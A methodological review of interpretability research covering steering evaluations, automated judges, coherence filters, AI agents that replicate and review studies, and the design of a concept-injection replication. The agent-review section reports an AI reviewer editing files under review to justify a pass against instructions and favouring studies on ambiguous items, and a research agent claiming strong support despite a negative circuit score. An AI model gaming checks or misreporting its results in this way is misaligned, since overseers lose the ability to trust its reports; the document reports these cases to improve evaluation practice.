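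In either case, meeting the requirement doesn't show that a feature is special. The researchers also labelled the kinds of effect by hand, and these labels are stronger evidence that real features differ from random directions. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that met the requirement had effects too inconsistent to classify, compared with 21–26% of the real features. None of the random directions made the model behave more like the Assistant.

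Some studies check an automated judge against a second one instead of human raters. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several traits at once, rescored one full set of results with a judge from another company. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.775 for the target traits and 0.860 for coherence, so the results are unlikely to depend on one model's quirks. But this agreement doesn't rule out errors that both judges make, such as passing a broken reply because it contains the right words.

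### A detector that flagged nothing

Researchers can also detect broken text with simple rules, which take little compute and give the same result every time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how much such rules can miss. Their standard detector flags a reply if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or has at least 21 identical characters in a row.

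They simultaneously amplified three features in Qwen3-1.7B that are linked to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. With this steering, the model wrote a recipe for tomato soup, explained a car engine or described how to change a tyre. Words such as "consciousness" and "existence" appeared in 32 of the 36 replies (88.9%), compared with about 3% without steering. The detector flagged none of the steered replies.

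The replies were nevertheless badly damaged. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the average ratio of different words to total words in each reply fell to 35% of its normal value. The model was reusing whole phrases, but the detector only catches repetition when the same word recurs immediately. The researchers conclude that steering put philosophical vocabulary into the replies, but not that the model wrote coherent recipes with a philosophical theme.

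In Llama-3.1-8B, they amplified a single feature, and its vocabulary appeared in 50–80% of the replies to the same requests. The text was slightly more varied than usual, and 83% of the replies passed a strict test for repetition. The detector again flagged nothing. A keyword count combined with this detector would therefore have indicated success in both models, but only the Llama result would have been sound.

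Word variety can miss damage too. When the researchers strongly suppressed the three Qwen features instead, variety stayed at 95% of normal while the detector flagged 31% of replies. A study that uses only one of these measures will miss failures that the other catches.

In the same study, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Claude Opus 4.7 twelve replies that the model under study had written with its AI-disclaimer feature strongly amplified, and asked for the concept behind them in 5 to 15 words. Two independent runs returned "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". This was a charitable reading. The label is probably right about the vocabulary, but at the same strength, only 12 of 96 replies to questions about the model's identity passed the strict repetition test. The prompt required a concept, which gave the labeller little reason to report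 damage. In another test, labellers saw steered and unsteered samples without knowing which were which, and described the steered ones as looping or repetitive in eight of ten cases.

### Test data that give away the answer

Before relying on a judge, researchers often measure its accuracy on examples with known answers. This can mislead them if something irrelevant also separates the right answers from the wrong ones. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found this problem in data for fuzzing, the method Heap and colleagues used. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet of text fit a feature's description.

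Chen examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The site's software cuts each positive snippet so that the feature's strongest activation is usually in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the description, reaches a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.979. The language models that read the description reached 0.838.

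The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, inferring which version had produced them. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on their reconstructed positions, and it still reaches 0.969. The shortcut therefore looks real, but the language models may not have used it, since they were mostly right in the few snippets where the middle-token rule is wrong. Chen also tested whether a similar shortcut changes which features seem best explained, using one scorer and 49 features, and found no clear sign that it does.

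Data for testing a steering judge could easily contain a shortcut of this kind. Suppose a researcher collects fluent replies about owls as successes and unsteered replies about other things as failures. A judge that passes anything containing "owl" will get every example right, then pass a page of "owl owl owl" in the real experiment. Chen proves a limit on how well such a rule can do:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

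Here D measures how much the distribution of the irrelevant cue differs between successes and failures, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If "owl" appears in 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, D is 0.8, and a rule that looks only for the word can reach 90%. If the word is equally common in both groups, the rule can't beat 50%. The failures in the test set should therefore include broken replies with as many concept words as the successes.

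Chen's other check gives the scorer a description of a different feature. With the right descriptions, a commercial scoring model's predictions of where features activate had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations on newly cut text. The correlation fell to 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled, so the scorer was clearly using them. A steering study can do the same by asking the judge whether replies under the "owl" vector are about castles. If the judge often passes them, it is accepting text merely because the text is strange. But a low pass rate doesn't rule out the main problem, since the judge could reject fragments about owls on the castle question and still pass them on the owl question.

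### Fluent text with the wrong effect

A coherence check can't help when the steered text is fluent but the judge's question is too coarse. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) examined features that seem to register whether a model knows a named person or thing. Earlier work had found such features in a smaller model, and Vicentino found one in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguished known from unknown names fairly well. Vicentino then tested whether these features could make the model better calibrated, so that it answers when it knows and declines when it doesn't.

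Steering with the best single feature had no effect, but switching off 200 features at once had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than switching off random sets of 200 would produce. A study that stopped there could have reported a strong effect on calibration, with the random sets as a suitable control.

Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were correct. For names that the model was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, correct answers fell from 8% to 0%, and replies that were neither fell from 30% to 23%. The model therefore answered more often, but all the additional answers were wrong. Measuring only whether it answered would have made this look like an improvement.

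Vicentino concludes that the features form a circuit that induces hallucination. The rise in wrong answers rules out better calibration, but it doesn't by itself show that the features have that role, because switching off 200 useful features might damage the model's recall in general. The same judge would have to check answers after removing other features that matter equally for recall but have nothing to do with recognising names, to separate the two explanations.

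### Filters that create an effect

Removing broken text before calculating the success rate can create a new error if steering breaks some kinds of reply more often than others. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts are about birds and always lead the model to mention owls, and that the other 80 never do. Steering with a vector that has no effect on the subject of the replies breaks half the replies to the bird prompts and three-quarters of the others. After filtering, 10 of the 30 remaining replies mention owls, so steering appears to raise the rate from 20% to 33%.

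If broken replies count as failures, the rate in this example instead falls from 20% to 10%. Neither figure shows how the vector affected the model's tendency to mention owls. If a study reports the number of broken replies in each arm, readers can calculate both rates and see how much the conclusion depends on how broken replies are counted. Comparing steered and unsteered replies to the same surviving prompts also removes the error in this example, because the replies to all 10 surviving bird prompts mention owls in both arms.

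Other studies keep every reply and combine a score for the concept with a score for coherence. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses the arithmetic mean of the two, so a broken reply with full marks for the concept gets half marks, as does a fluent reply that ignores the concept. This causes little trouble if some steering strength produces replies that do well on both. If none does, as in the Llama-405B experiment on concept injection, steering that is too weak can get the same average as steering that is too strong.

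*From Geometry to Behavior* combines scores using the harmonic mean, which stays low if any of them is low. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 for analogy, fluency and correctness have an ordinary average of 2.3 and a harmonic mean of 1.4. The harmonic mean has to be calculated separately for each reply. If half the replies are broken but full of the concept, and the other half are fluent but ignore it, the average concept and coherence scores are both 50%. The harmonic mean of those averages is also 50%, even though no reply is both coherent and about the concept.

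A threshold on average coherence has the same weakness. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) considers only steering strengths that keep at least 90% of the baseline's coherence, then chooses the one that produces the most of the desired trait. If such a rule uses averages, a strength could pass even if a tenth of its replies were complete nonsense, and those replies could raise the average trait score by 10 points.

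*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses a judge to decide separately whether each reply succeeds and whether it is coherent, and automatically counts an incoherent reply as a failure. This rule would reduce the false effect in the dose-response example, but how much depends on whether the judge's mistakes about coherence and about the concept occur in the same replies. Suppose the judge misses the damage in 20% of broken replies. If these mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes about the concept, the false rate at high strength falls from 18% to 3.6%. If the judge misses damage mainly in replies where it also wrongly detects the concept, the rate could be as high as 12%.

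### Filters that hide an effect

A strict coherence filter can also remove genuine successes when the behaviour being steered towards looks like incoherence. Suppose that steering works in 40% of replies, and that the filter wrongly rejects half of those successes but only 5% of the other replies. The measured success rate falls from 40% to 26% among the surviving replies, or to 20% if the study counts rejected replies as failures.

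The wording of a coherence prompt can cause this. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reproduces a prompt from earlier work on persona vectors, which steer a model's character traits. An answer must contain "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion" to score the full 100 points for coherence, but the prompt also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. In a study that steers a model to hallucinate, a judge that follows the first instruction will mark down the replies in which the steering worked. The coherence prompt in *ORBIT* avoids this conflict by telling the judge to ignore factual correctness. But it requires the answer to respond to the question, so it could penalise a vector that makes the model evasive or fixated on another subject.

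Filters based on probability can fail in both directions. A common measure is the average negative log-likelihood of the steered text under the unsteered model:

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply. A high value means that the unsteered model assigns the text a low probability. The NLL can miss broken text, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen preregistered a screen of 50 features in Qwen that required the NLL to stay below twice its normal value. The only feature the screen flagged had produced strings of single words separated by commas, with an NLL of 0.41 compared with a baseline of 0.33. The commas also kept the strings from triggering the rule against repeated words.

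The same limit would have rejected the study's main example from Qwen. When the researchers amplified the AI-disclaimer feature, disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4% of replies and the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher. The NLL rose to 6.8 times its baseline, partly because NLL measures how surprising text is, and a new voice is surprising even when the writing is fluent. Many of those replies did recycle phrases, so rejecting them would have been partly justified. But the limit will also accept text that loops, because repetition is predictable.

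Rules about repetition can be too strict in a different way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call a reply intact if it repeats no sequence of five words and at least 60% of its words are different. With one feature moderately amplified, replies about soup, engines and tyres had 92% of their usual variety, but only 16% counted as intact, so a filter that required intact text would have removed most of them. Recipes and instructions contain lists, which repeat phrases even when nothing is wrong. Comparing each reply with unsteered replies to the same prompt avoids this problem, because the unsteered replies contain the same kinds of list.

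Some real effects survive strict filters. In Gemma-2-2B, suppressing a similar disclaimer feature made the model speak as "we" in all 36 replies, compared with about 6% of replies without steering. Word variety was 98% of normal, and 89% of the replies were intact.

A researcher can test a coherence filter before using it by having people write fluent replies that show the behaviour. If the filter rejects many of them, it is penalising the behaviour. The researcher can also report the success rate at several coherence thresholds. An effect that comes from broken text should disappear as the threshold rises, while a real one should persist among the most coherent replies, provided the filter passed the first test.

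Researchers also need to choose the steering strength without looking at the success rate. *ORBIT* searches for a suitable strength using a coherence judge that is told to ignore alignment and style. This prevents researchers from choosing a strength that damages the text because the concept score peaked there, but it can still hide an effect that appears only at strengths the judge rejects.

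## AI agents that replicate and review interpretability work

The judges in the steering studies only read replies. An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code and chooses its next step from the results, so it can do far more of a replication. Researchers now use agents to repeat interpretability experiments and to review them.

### Reviewing a study by running its code

*The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, a reviewer that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It receives a study's plan, data, code, code walkthrough and final report, and answers a checklist of pass-or-fail questions, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results. To test reproducibility, a fresh session repeats the experiment without the report, so it can't copy the conclusions, and another agent compares the results. To test generalizability, an agent looks for a new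 model or dataset on which the finding holds.

The generalizability test is lenient because the agent gets up to three attempts and needs only one working example. If a false finding had a 20% chance of appearing to hold on any given model, it would pass the test 49% of the time.

The researchers tried MechEvalAgent on 30 studies: ten in which an AI agent had tried to replicate a published result, ten in which an agent had investigated an open-ended question, and ten code repositories by human researchers. Each study also had one expert reviewer, an author of the paper, who used the same checklist. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on 86.4% of verdicts for the agent replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. Some of this agreement would occur by chance because most items pass. Two reviewers who each passed a random three-quarters of the items would agree 62.5% of the time.

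The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and reported 51 more, so 43% of its 118 problems were its own. The agent-only share was 22.6% for coherence, 55.3% for reproducibility and 57.1% for generalizability. (An appendix gives an average of 4.57 agent-only problems per study, which would make 137 in all. That nearly equals the 138 problems that the agent and the experts found between them, so the appendix probably mislabels the total.)

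The circuit score that didn't match on the rerun came from a study of acronym completion. The agent traced the mismatch to the original code, which had computed the score on only the first 20 examples, and the report didn't mention this. In another study, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

Some of the 51 may be false alarms. MechEvalAgent reviewed each study three times and failed an item if any run failed it, so every sound item had three chances to fail by mistake. Agreement with the experts rose to 89.4% when an item failed only if at least two of the three runs failed it. The agent and the experts disagreed most about redundant code, where the agent sometimes penalised studies for correcting an earlier error, even though its instructions excluded such cases. The experts rated the agent's verdicts above 4.7 out of 5 on average,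 but they had read its reasons and were judging their own system.

The most striking failure came from a research agent that tried to replicate the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which Mahale also searched for. In this task, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". Researchers score a circuit by how much of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" it retains on its own. The agent's circuit scored −4.2%, which means that it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent concluded in its report that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. MechEvalAgent failed the study on this point. *The Story is Not the Science* suggests that the research agent may have memorised the published result, which would explain why it confidently contradicted its own data.

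The researchers also tested a version of the reviewer that saw only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average because both versions marked too many items as failed. This supports letting the reviewer run the code, although a reviewer that can't run anything has little basis for passing a reproducibility item.

MechEvalAgent usually reviewed agent-written studies in under 30 minutes and human repositories in about an hour, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average. But it needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers had to restrict its access and track changes. It also tended to resolve ambiguous items in the study's favour. The experts found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one of them, a neuron's reported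 effect of +0.13 came from a single translation task instead of the average over all the tasks.

### Matching the published answer

A common way to test a research agent is to give it a question that people have already answered and compare the answers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this for six published circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in each circuit and had to work out what each one does. It proposed several hypotheses, tested them with experiments such as activation patching, and revised them, making about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper.

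The agent's answers often matched, but it did no better than a single call to Claude with a fixed set of experimental results. Matching was also easier for some circuits than others. One circuit, which compares years, has only two published roles, one for attention heads and one for the other components, so GPT-5 could have chosen correctly from a description that merely implied the type of component.

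Haklay and colleagues give three reasons to distrust this kind of test. One is that the published explanation may be incomplete. The original paper on the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M describes head 6 in layer 2 as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately would lose marks. The 42% figure doesn't refute the original label, however, because the head could attend to the previous token more consistently on IOI prompts.

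Comparing final answers also hides how the agent reached them. For example, the agent tested whether one attention head's role extended beyond people by replacing the two names with "the company" and "the client". The single call to Claude couldn't run this test, but it would get the same score for the same description.

Most damagingly, the model may already know the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude said it didn't know the published findings about another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, but then guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

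Memorisation was hard to detect in Claude's work. Claude never mentioned that it knew the IOI task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and made mistakes. So if an agent gives imperfect answers in its own words, that is weak evidence that it worked them out from its experiments.

To find out whether the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones:

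(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy changed little as α rose to 0.7, then fell substantially. It should have stayed the same if Claude relied only on memory, so Claude did use the data. Up to 0.7, Claude could have either filled the gaps from memory or recovered the pattern from the remaining signal. A sharper test would show Claude one head's real results labeled with another head's number. If Claude described the labeled head rather than the head that produced the results, it would be working from memory.

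### Swapping heads instead of comparing answers

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. A head has one set of weights (KQ) that determines where it attends and another (OV) that determines what it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately, measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, and average the two:

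distance = ½ × (√JSD after the KQ swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score can range from −1 to 1.

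Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts'. In four tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts', but in the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, there was no clear relationship.

A model can't raise this score by recalling the words of a paper, though it could still recall which heads belong together. The bigger limitation is that the score doesn't depend on the descriptions, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but gave every group the wrong role would get the same score as one that also got the roles right. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

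### Finding one feature among 131,072

A sparse-autoencoder feature's number is harder to guess than an attention head's likely role. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a concept, such as cats, Portuguese or tax filing. They write test texts, see which features respond, and submit one feature per task. The benchmark compares the submitted feature with one that experts selected from Neuronpedia. Ten agents attempted each of 20 tasks three times, without network access.

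| Measure | What it tests | Expert features | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | How strongly the feature responds to the concept relative to the rest of the dictionary | 100 (by definition) | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | How well it separates texts about the concept from other texts | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | How much the concept increases in steered replies | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
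| Overall | The average of the three | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

To measure steering, GPT-4o reads three replies to each prompt in shuffled order: one without steering, one steered with the feature, and one steered with a random direction of the same length. It rates how much of the concept each contains, from 0 to 4, without knowing which is which. If T is the average rating,

steering score = 100 × max(0, (T for the feature − the higher T of the two controls) / 4)

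Shuffling the replies prevents the judge from favouring the steered one because of its label, but the judge can still tell that a Portuguese reply to an English question was steered. The random direction is also a weak control, for the reasons found in the blackmail experiments.

The judge flags broken text separately, and the steering score includes no penalty for it. For property listings, one feature increased the concept by 0.944 of the full scale but broke 52.5% of the replies. Another increased it by 0.900 and broke 32.5%, so it scores lower despite breaking fewer replies.

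The experts chose most of their features using the evaluation texts, which gives those features an advantage on activation. But this doesn't explain some of the agents' errors, which show that an agent can design a good experiment and still misread the results. For Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible test with the same sentence in three languages, then submitted a feature that responded more to English (4.50) than to Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded at 70.25 to a medical history containing no symptoms, and called this negligible in its report. Opus 5 had been more careful with cats, where it rejected a feature after finding that "copycat killer" activated it more than a mention of a real cat did.

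### Measuring instead of judging plausibility

Someone who reads only an agent's explanation can't tell whether it is right. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore test what explanations predict. In their system, CHIVE, an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, proposes causes, and edits the prompt to test them. The system then samples new replies and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

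In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code. The function randomNum(max, min) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected the parameter names caused the error. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 replies with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

CHIVE counts a claim that an edit matters as true if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes by 15 or less. The false claims are useful test cases because each was plausible enough for the investigator to try. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as correct answers, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

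They used these measured results to test three tools that read a model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words, and one that answers questions about them. An agent had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, and none of the tools made it more accurate than an agent that saw only the conversation. This held for two target models and for agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, which can look like an explanation, but the tool that describes activations explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

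In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such outputs only as suggestive evidence. That advice is sound, although most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and the tools may be more useful for complex ones. CHIVE also tests only which parts of a prompt cause a behaviour, so it can't confirm a claim about which components inside the model produce it.

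### One model in several roles

Agents can cheaply run checks that people rarely have time for. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1–2. Most reviewers never run a study's code, but MechEvalAgent can rerun it three times with the same checklist.

When one model runs, judges and reviews an experiment, its errors can affect all three steps. In *The Story is Not the Science*, the replicator is the same model in a fresh session. It can't see the original report, but it has the same training and may make the same choices. The acronym error was found because the original agent had used 20 of the examples and the replicator used all of them. If both had used the same 20, the scores would have matched and the study would have passed.

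Using a model from another company as the judge doesn't necessarily help. Claude and GPT-5 both recalled the IOI circuit, presumably because both had trained on text about it. If the published account were wrong, Claude could repeat the mistake and GPT-5 could mark it correct. Running more tests would not remove this shared error.

The −4.2% case is evidence that agents can still catch each other's errors, at least when a number in the record contradicts the conclusion. CHIVE routinely produces such numbers, but a model may still have to count the behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used CHIVE to study Qwen3.6-27B, with Claude models in every other role. Claude Opus 4.6 found the behaviours, wrote a yes-or-no question to define each one, and designed the edits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered these questions for every reply, and another call to Opus scored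 the investigation.

As in the steering studies, an edit could seem to have an effect because the judge, here Sonnet, makes more mistakes on the edited replies. Chance could also produce an apparent effect, because this study sampled only ten replies per prompt. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the measured rate will still change by 50 percentage points or more about 4% of the time. With 30 replies, as in the randomNum case, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time. For randomNum, a few lines of code could also replace the judge by checking whether each reply gives the right range.

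## Designing and reporting a replication

Suppose a team wants to find out whether Lindsey's concept-injection result holds in a newly released open-weight model with 60 layers. The team has a small budget and no experience with this model. The team writes the whole plan before generating any replies.

### The claim and the sample size

Lindsey's claim has so many qualifications that hardly any result from a new model could count against it. The team therefore tests the narrower claim that, at the layer and strength that work best in a pilot, the model reports the injection and names the concept for at least 5% of words. A reply is a hit if it meets Lindsey's four conditions.

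The 5% threshold is a quarter of Lindsey's best rate for Claude Opus 4.1, which leaves room for a faithful replication to score lower. But a model that names fewer than one injected concept in twenty would be of little use for monitoring its own state. The threshold also determines the sample size. If none of 59 words produces a hit, the 95% upper bound on the hit rate is just under 5%. Lowering the bound to 2% would take 149 words with no hits, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

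Each word gets one reply, because further replies to the same word add little information about other words. The team uses Lindsey's 50 words, which alone would give a bound of 5.8%, and draws nine more at random from the 771 that *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* added. The bound holds even if some words are easier than others, because the chance that all 59 fail is at most (1 − p̄)^59, where p̄ is their average success rate. The bound doesn't extend to other words, because the team didn't draw all 59 at random.

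The team also needs a threshold for a positive verdict. It scores each reply twice, once for the injected word and once for another word from the list. If the injection did not affect which word the model names, a hit would be equally likely for either word, and the probability that five hits would all be for injected words would be 1/32, or about 3%. The team therefore requires at least five hits for injected words and none for the others.

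| True success rate | No hits: excludes 5% or more | 1–4 hits: undetermined | 5 or more hits: effect found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 55% | 45% | below 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 78% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 28% | 72% |
| 20% | below 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The design can distinguish a rate like Lindsey's from a negligible one, but it is poor at confirming a weak effect, so a team interested in rates near 5% needs several times as many words.

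### What the team can match

| Part of the experiment | Lindsey | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude, closed | A different model, unavoidably |
| Injection code | Anthropic's own | The team's own, unavoidably |
| Vector | Activations for "Tell me about" the word, minus the average for other words | Same recipe |
| Words | 50 | The same 50 and nine more |
| Question | Explains that researchers may inject "thoughts", then asks | Same wording |
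| Layer and strength | Best of many, about two-thirds of the way through | Best of a pilot |
| Scoring | A Claude model, four conditions | Two people, same four conditions |

Jacopin prints a table like this for the rhyme study and says that the row that most limits his conclusions is the one on how he found the features. In this replication, it is the row on the model. The team keeps Lindsey's wording because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the prompt alone could turn a negligible effect into a large one. It deliberately doesn't copy Lindsey's injection layer, because injection worked best a quarter of the way through Llama-3.1-405B.

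### Choosing the layer and strength

For the pilot, the team draws 20 other words and tests them at nine depths, from 10% to 90% of the network, and at four strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8). This produces 720 replies, which an automated judge scores. The team then chooses the setting with the most hits among those where at least half the replies are coherent. If there is a tie or there are no hits, it chooses the setting where injection most increases the model's preference for "yes" on the detection question relative to unrelated questions.

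The best rate in the pilot can't be reported as the final result. If all 36 settings had a true rate of 5%, the best would still show 15% or more about 94% of the time by chance. Testing the chosen setting on the 59 fresh words avoids this selection bias.

A pilot with no hits still puts an upper bound on the hit rate. With 20 words per setting, that bound is 13.9% at 95% confidence, and the team can state it for all 36 settings at once without correcting for the number of tests. If the statement were false, at least one setting would have a true rate of 13.9% or more, and that setting would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no hits.

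Strength is easy to get wrong, as bamdad found in *Same size, different mind*, a blog post about injecting six concepts into Qwen2.5 models. The first runs gave no hits in 216 trials on any model. Both controls were also at zero, and the judge correctly passed an ideal reply, so the null looked sound. Then bamdad measured how far the injection moved the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

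KL = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / p′(token)]

Here p is the probability of a token without the injection and p′ the probability with it. The KL was 0.012 for the concept vectors and 0.009 for random ones, so the injection barely changed the token probabilities. The injection strength came from a study that had tuned it for coherent steering, and it was 4 to 18 times too weak. Luo and colleagues show that the KL grows roughly with the square of the strength when the intervention is small, so a quarter of the intended strength produces about a sixteenth of the intended KL.

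After one correction, chosen without looking at detection rates, bamdad got 5 hits in 216 trials on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and none in the controls. The post's 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.8% is too narrow. It would be about 0.8% to 5.3% even if the replies were independent, and the replies cover only six concepts. The positive result is tentative, but the low KL is good evidence that the original null result was uninformative. The team will record the KL at every setting in its pilot.

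### A positive control of the right size

The best positive control is a copy of the new model that the team has trained to report injections. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model succeeded in 1 of 240 trials before training and in 85% of trials with new concepts afterwards, at moderate strengths.

A model that succeeds 85% of the time is too easy a test, because even a faulty experiment might detect it. The team therefore saves versions of the model during training and uses one that succeeds about 20% of the time on a separate set of words. This version must produce at least five hits from the 59 words, with the same code, prompt and scoring. If it doesn't, the team can't interpret a null result from the original model.

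Luo and colleagues recommend finding the weakest signal that a test can detect before drawing a negative conclusion. The team can do this by diluting the concept vector v with a random direction r of the same length and at right angles to it:

mixture = c·v + √(1 − c²)·r

Lowering c from 1 towards 0 shows how much of the concept the trained copy needs before it reports anything.

If training is too expensive, the team can run its code on an open model in which others have found the effect using the same measurement. bamdad took the first null on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as a sign of a fault because others had reported the effect in that model. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had found it mainly in probabilities, so zero hits in sampled replies were to be expected even from working code. The KL divergence revealed the fault.

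### Controls, broken text and permitted changes

The confirmatory run has five arms, each with one reply for each of the 59 words.

| Arm | Explanation that it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Concept vector, detection question | None: this is the main result |
| No injection, detection question | The model says yes out of habit |
| Random direction, detection question | Any disturbance produces a report |
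| Concept vector, unrelated question whose answer is no | Injection pushes the model towards "yes" in general |
| Concept vector, switched off before the reply begins | The vector puts the word into the reply directly |

The last arm follows Jacopin's advice, based on his rhyme experiment, to count the results again whenever the injected word can meet the success criterion by itself.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that researchers usually match random controls to the length of the concept vector, which equalises the size of the intervention but not how much it disrupts the model. The paper instead adjusts each random direction, as Luo and colleagues do, until its KL divergence on neutral text equals that of the concept vector, without using the behaviour under test.

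To classify broken text, the team uses Lederman and Mahowald's categories for replies: coherent, denying introspection, garbled, off topic and hallucinated. Every reply stays in the denominator, as in Lindsey's study, and broken replies count as failures. The team also reports the rate among unbroken replies, which is the only kind of rate Lederman and Mahowald reported. For Llama, they also kept only strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more. With hundreds of concepts per setting, chance hardly affects their figures, but the figures describe strengths chosen because detection was high there.

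Two people label all 295 replies in shuffled order, without being told which arm each reply came from, though they will sometimes be able to guess the arm from garbled text. In a larger study, people would label a random sample from every arm, and the researchers would use those labels to correct the judge's rates separately for each arm.

The plan also lists the changes the team may make after it starts. The team may fix a bug if it found the bug through a check that doesn't reveal the number of hits. One such check is to inject a vector at strength zero, which should leave the output unchanged. Jacopin ran a similar check by replacing a prompt's activations with identical ones, and an early failure exposed a bug. If a fix changes the injection, the team repeats the confirmatory run on 59 unused reserve words that it drew at the start. Any other change makes the result exploratory.

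### What to publish

Readers need the number of hits, broken replies and total replies for every layer and strength in the pilot, not just the best combination. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post reporting a null result, shows why. It lists the layers tested, so readers could later see that none came before layer 70. It also links to the code, the set-up for running the compressed model, and the raw replies with the judge's verdicts, so anyone who disagrees with the judge can score the same replies again.

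Saving raw replies also protects researchers against grading failures. In one of bamdad's early runs, the account that paid for the judge ran out of credit, and some trials were recorded as failures because they had not been scored. bamdad then set the judge to stop with an error whenever it returned no valid verdict, and regraded a later batch from saved replies without running the model again.

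The judge's full prompt is as important to report as its name and version. Lederman and Mahowald published the instructions they gave their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, so readers know that it accepted loosely related words.

Numerical precision and software versions can change results even when the model stays the same. In Jacopin's work, a different software version moved one probability from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical weights. In another case, the code split a word wrongly and measured the probability of "self" instead of "myself". The record should therefore include the precision of the weights, the software versions, the tokens measured, and the exact positions where the injection starts and stops.

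Jacopin's repository has three levels. The first holds the stored results behind every number, the second holds scripts that recompute the tables in minutes without a GPU, and the third holds everything needed to rerun the experiments. Most readers will use only the second. Luo and colleagues kept their failed and abandoned runs, so readers can see how many attempts preceded the reported one. Each deviation from the plan needs a date, a reason and a note of what results the team had seen by then.

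### The Dead Salmons workflow

The list above covers the experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow for the explanation that researchers draw from it. It treats an explanation e as a simpler model that predicts how the network would respond to a set of questions, such as "What would the reply be if this vector were added at layer 20?" The error of the explanation is

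L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's response to q, response that e predicts)

where D measures the mismatch. Researchers have to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and D.

| Step | In the concept-injection study |
| --- | --- |
| Specify the target | Replies to the detection question, for these words and injections |
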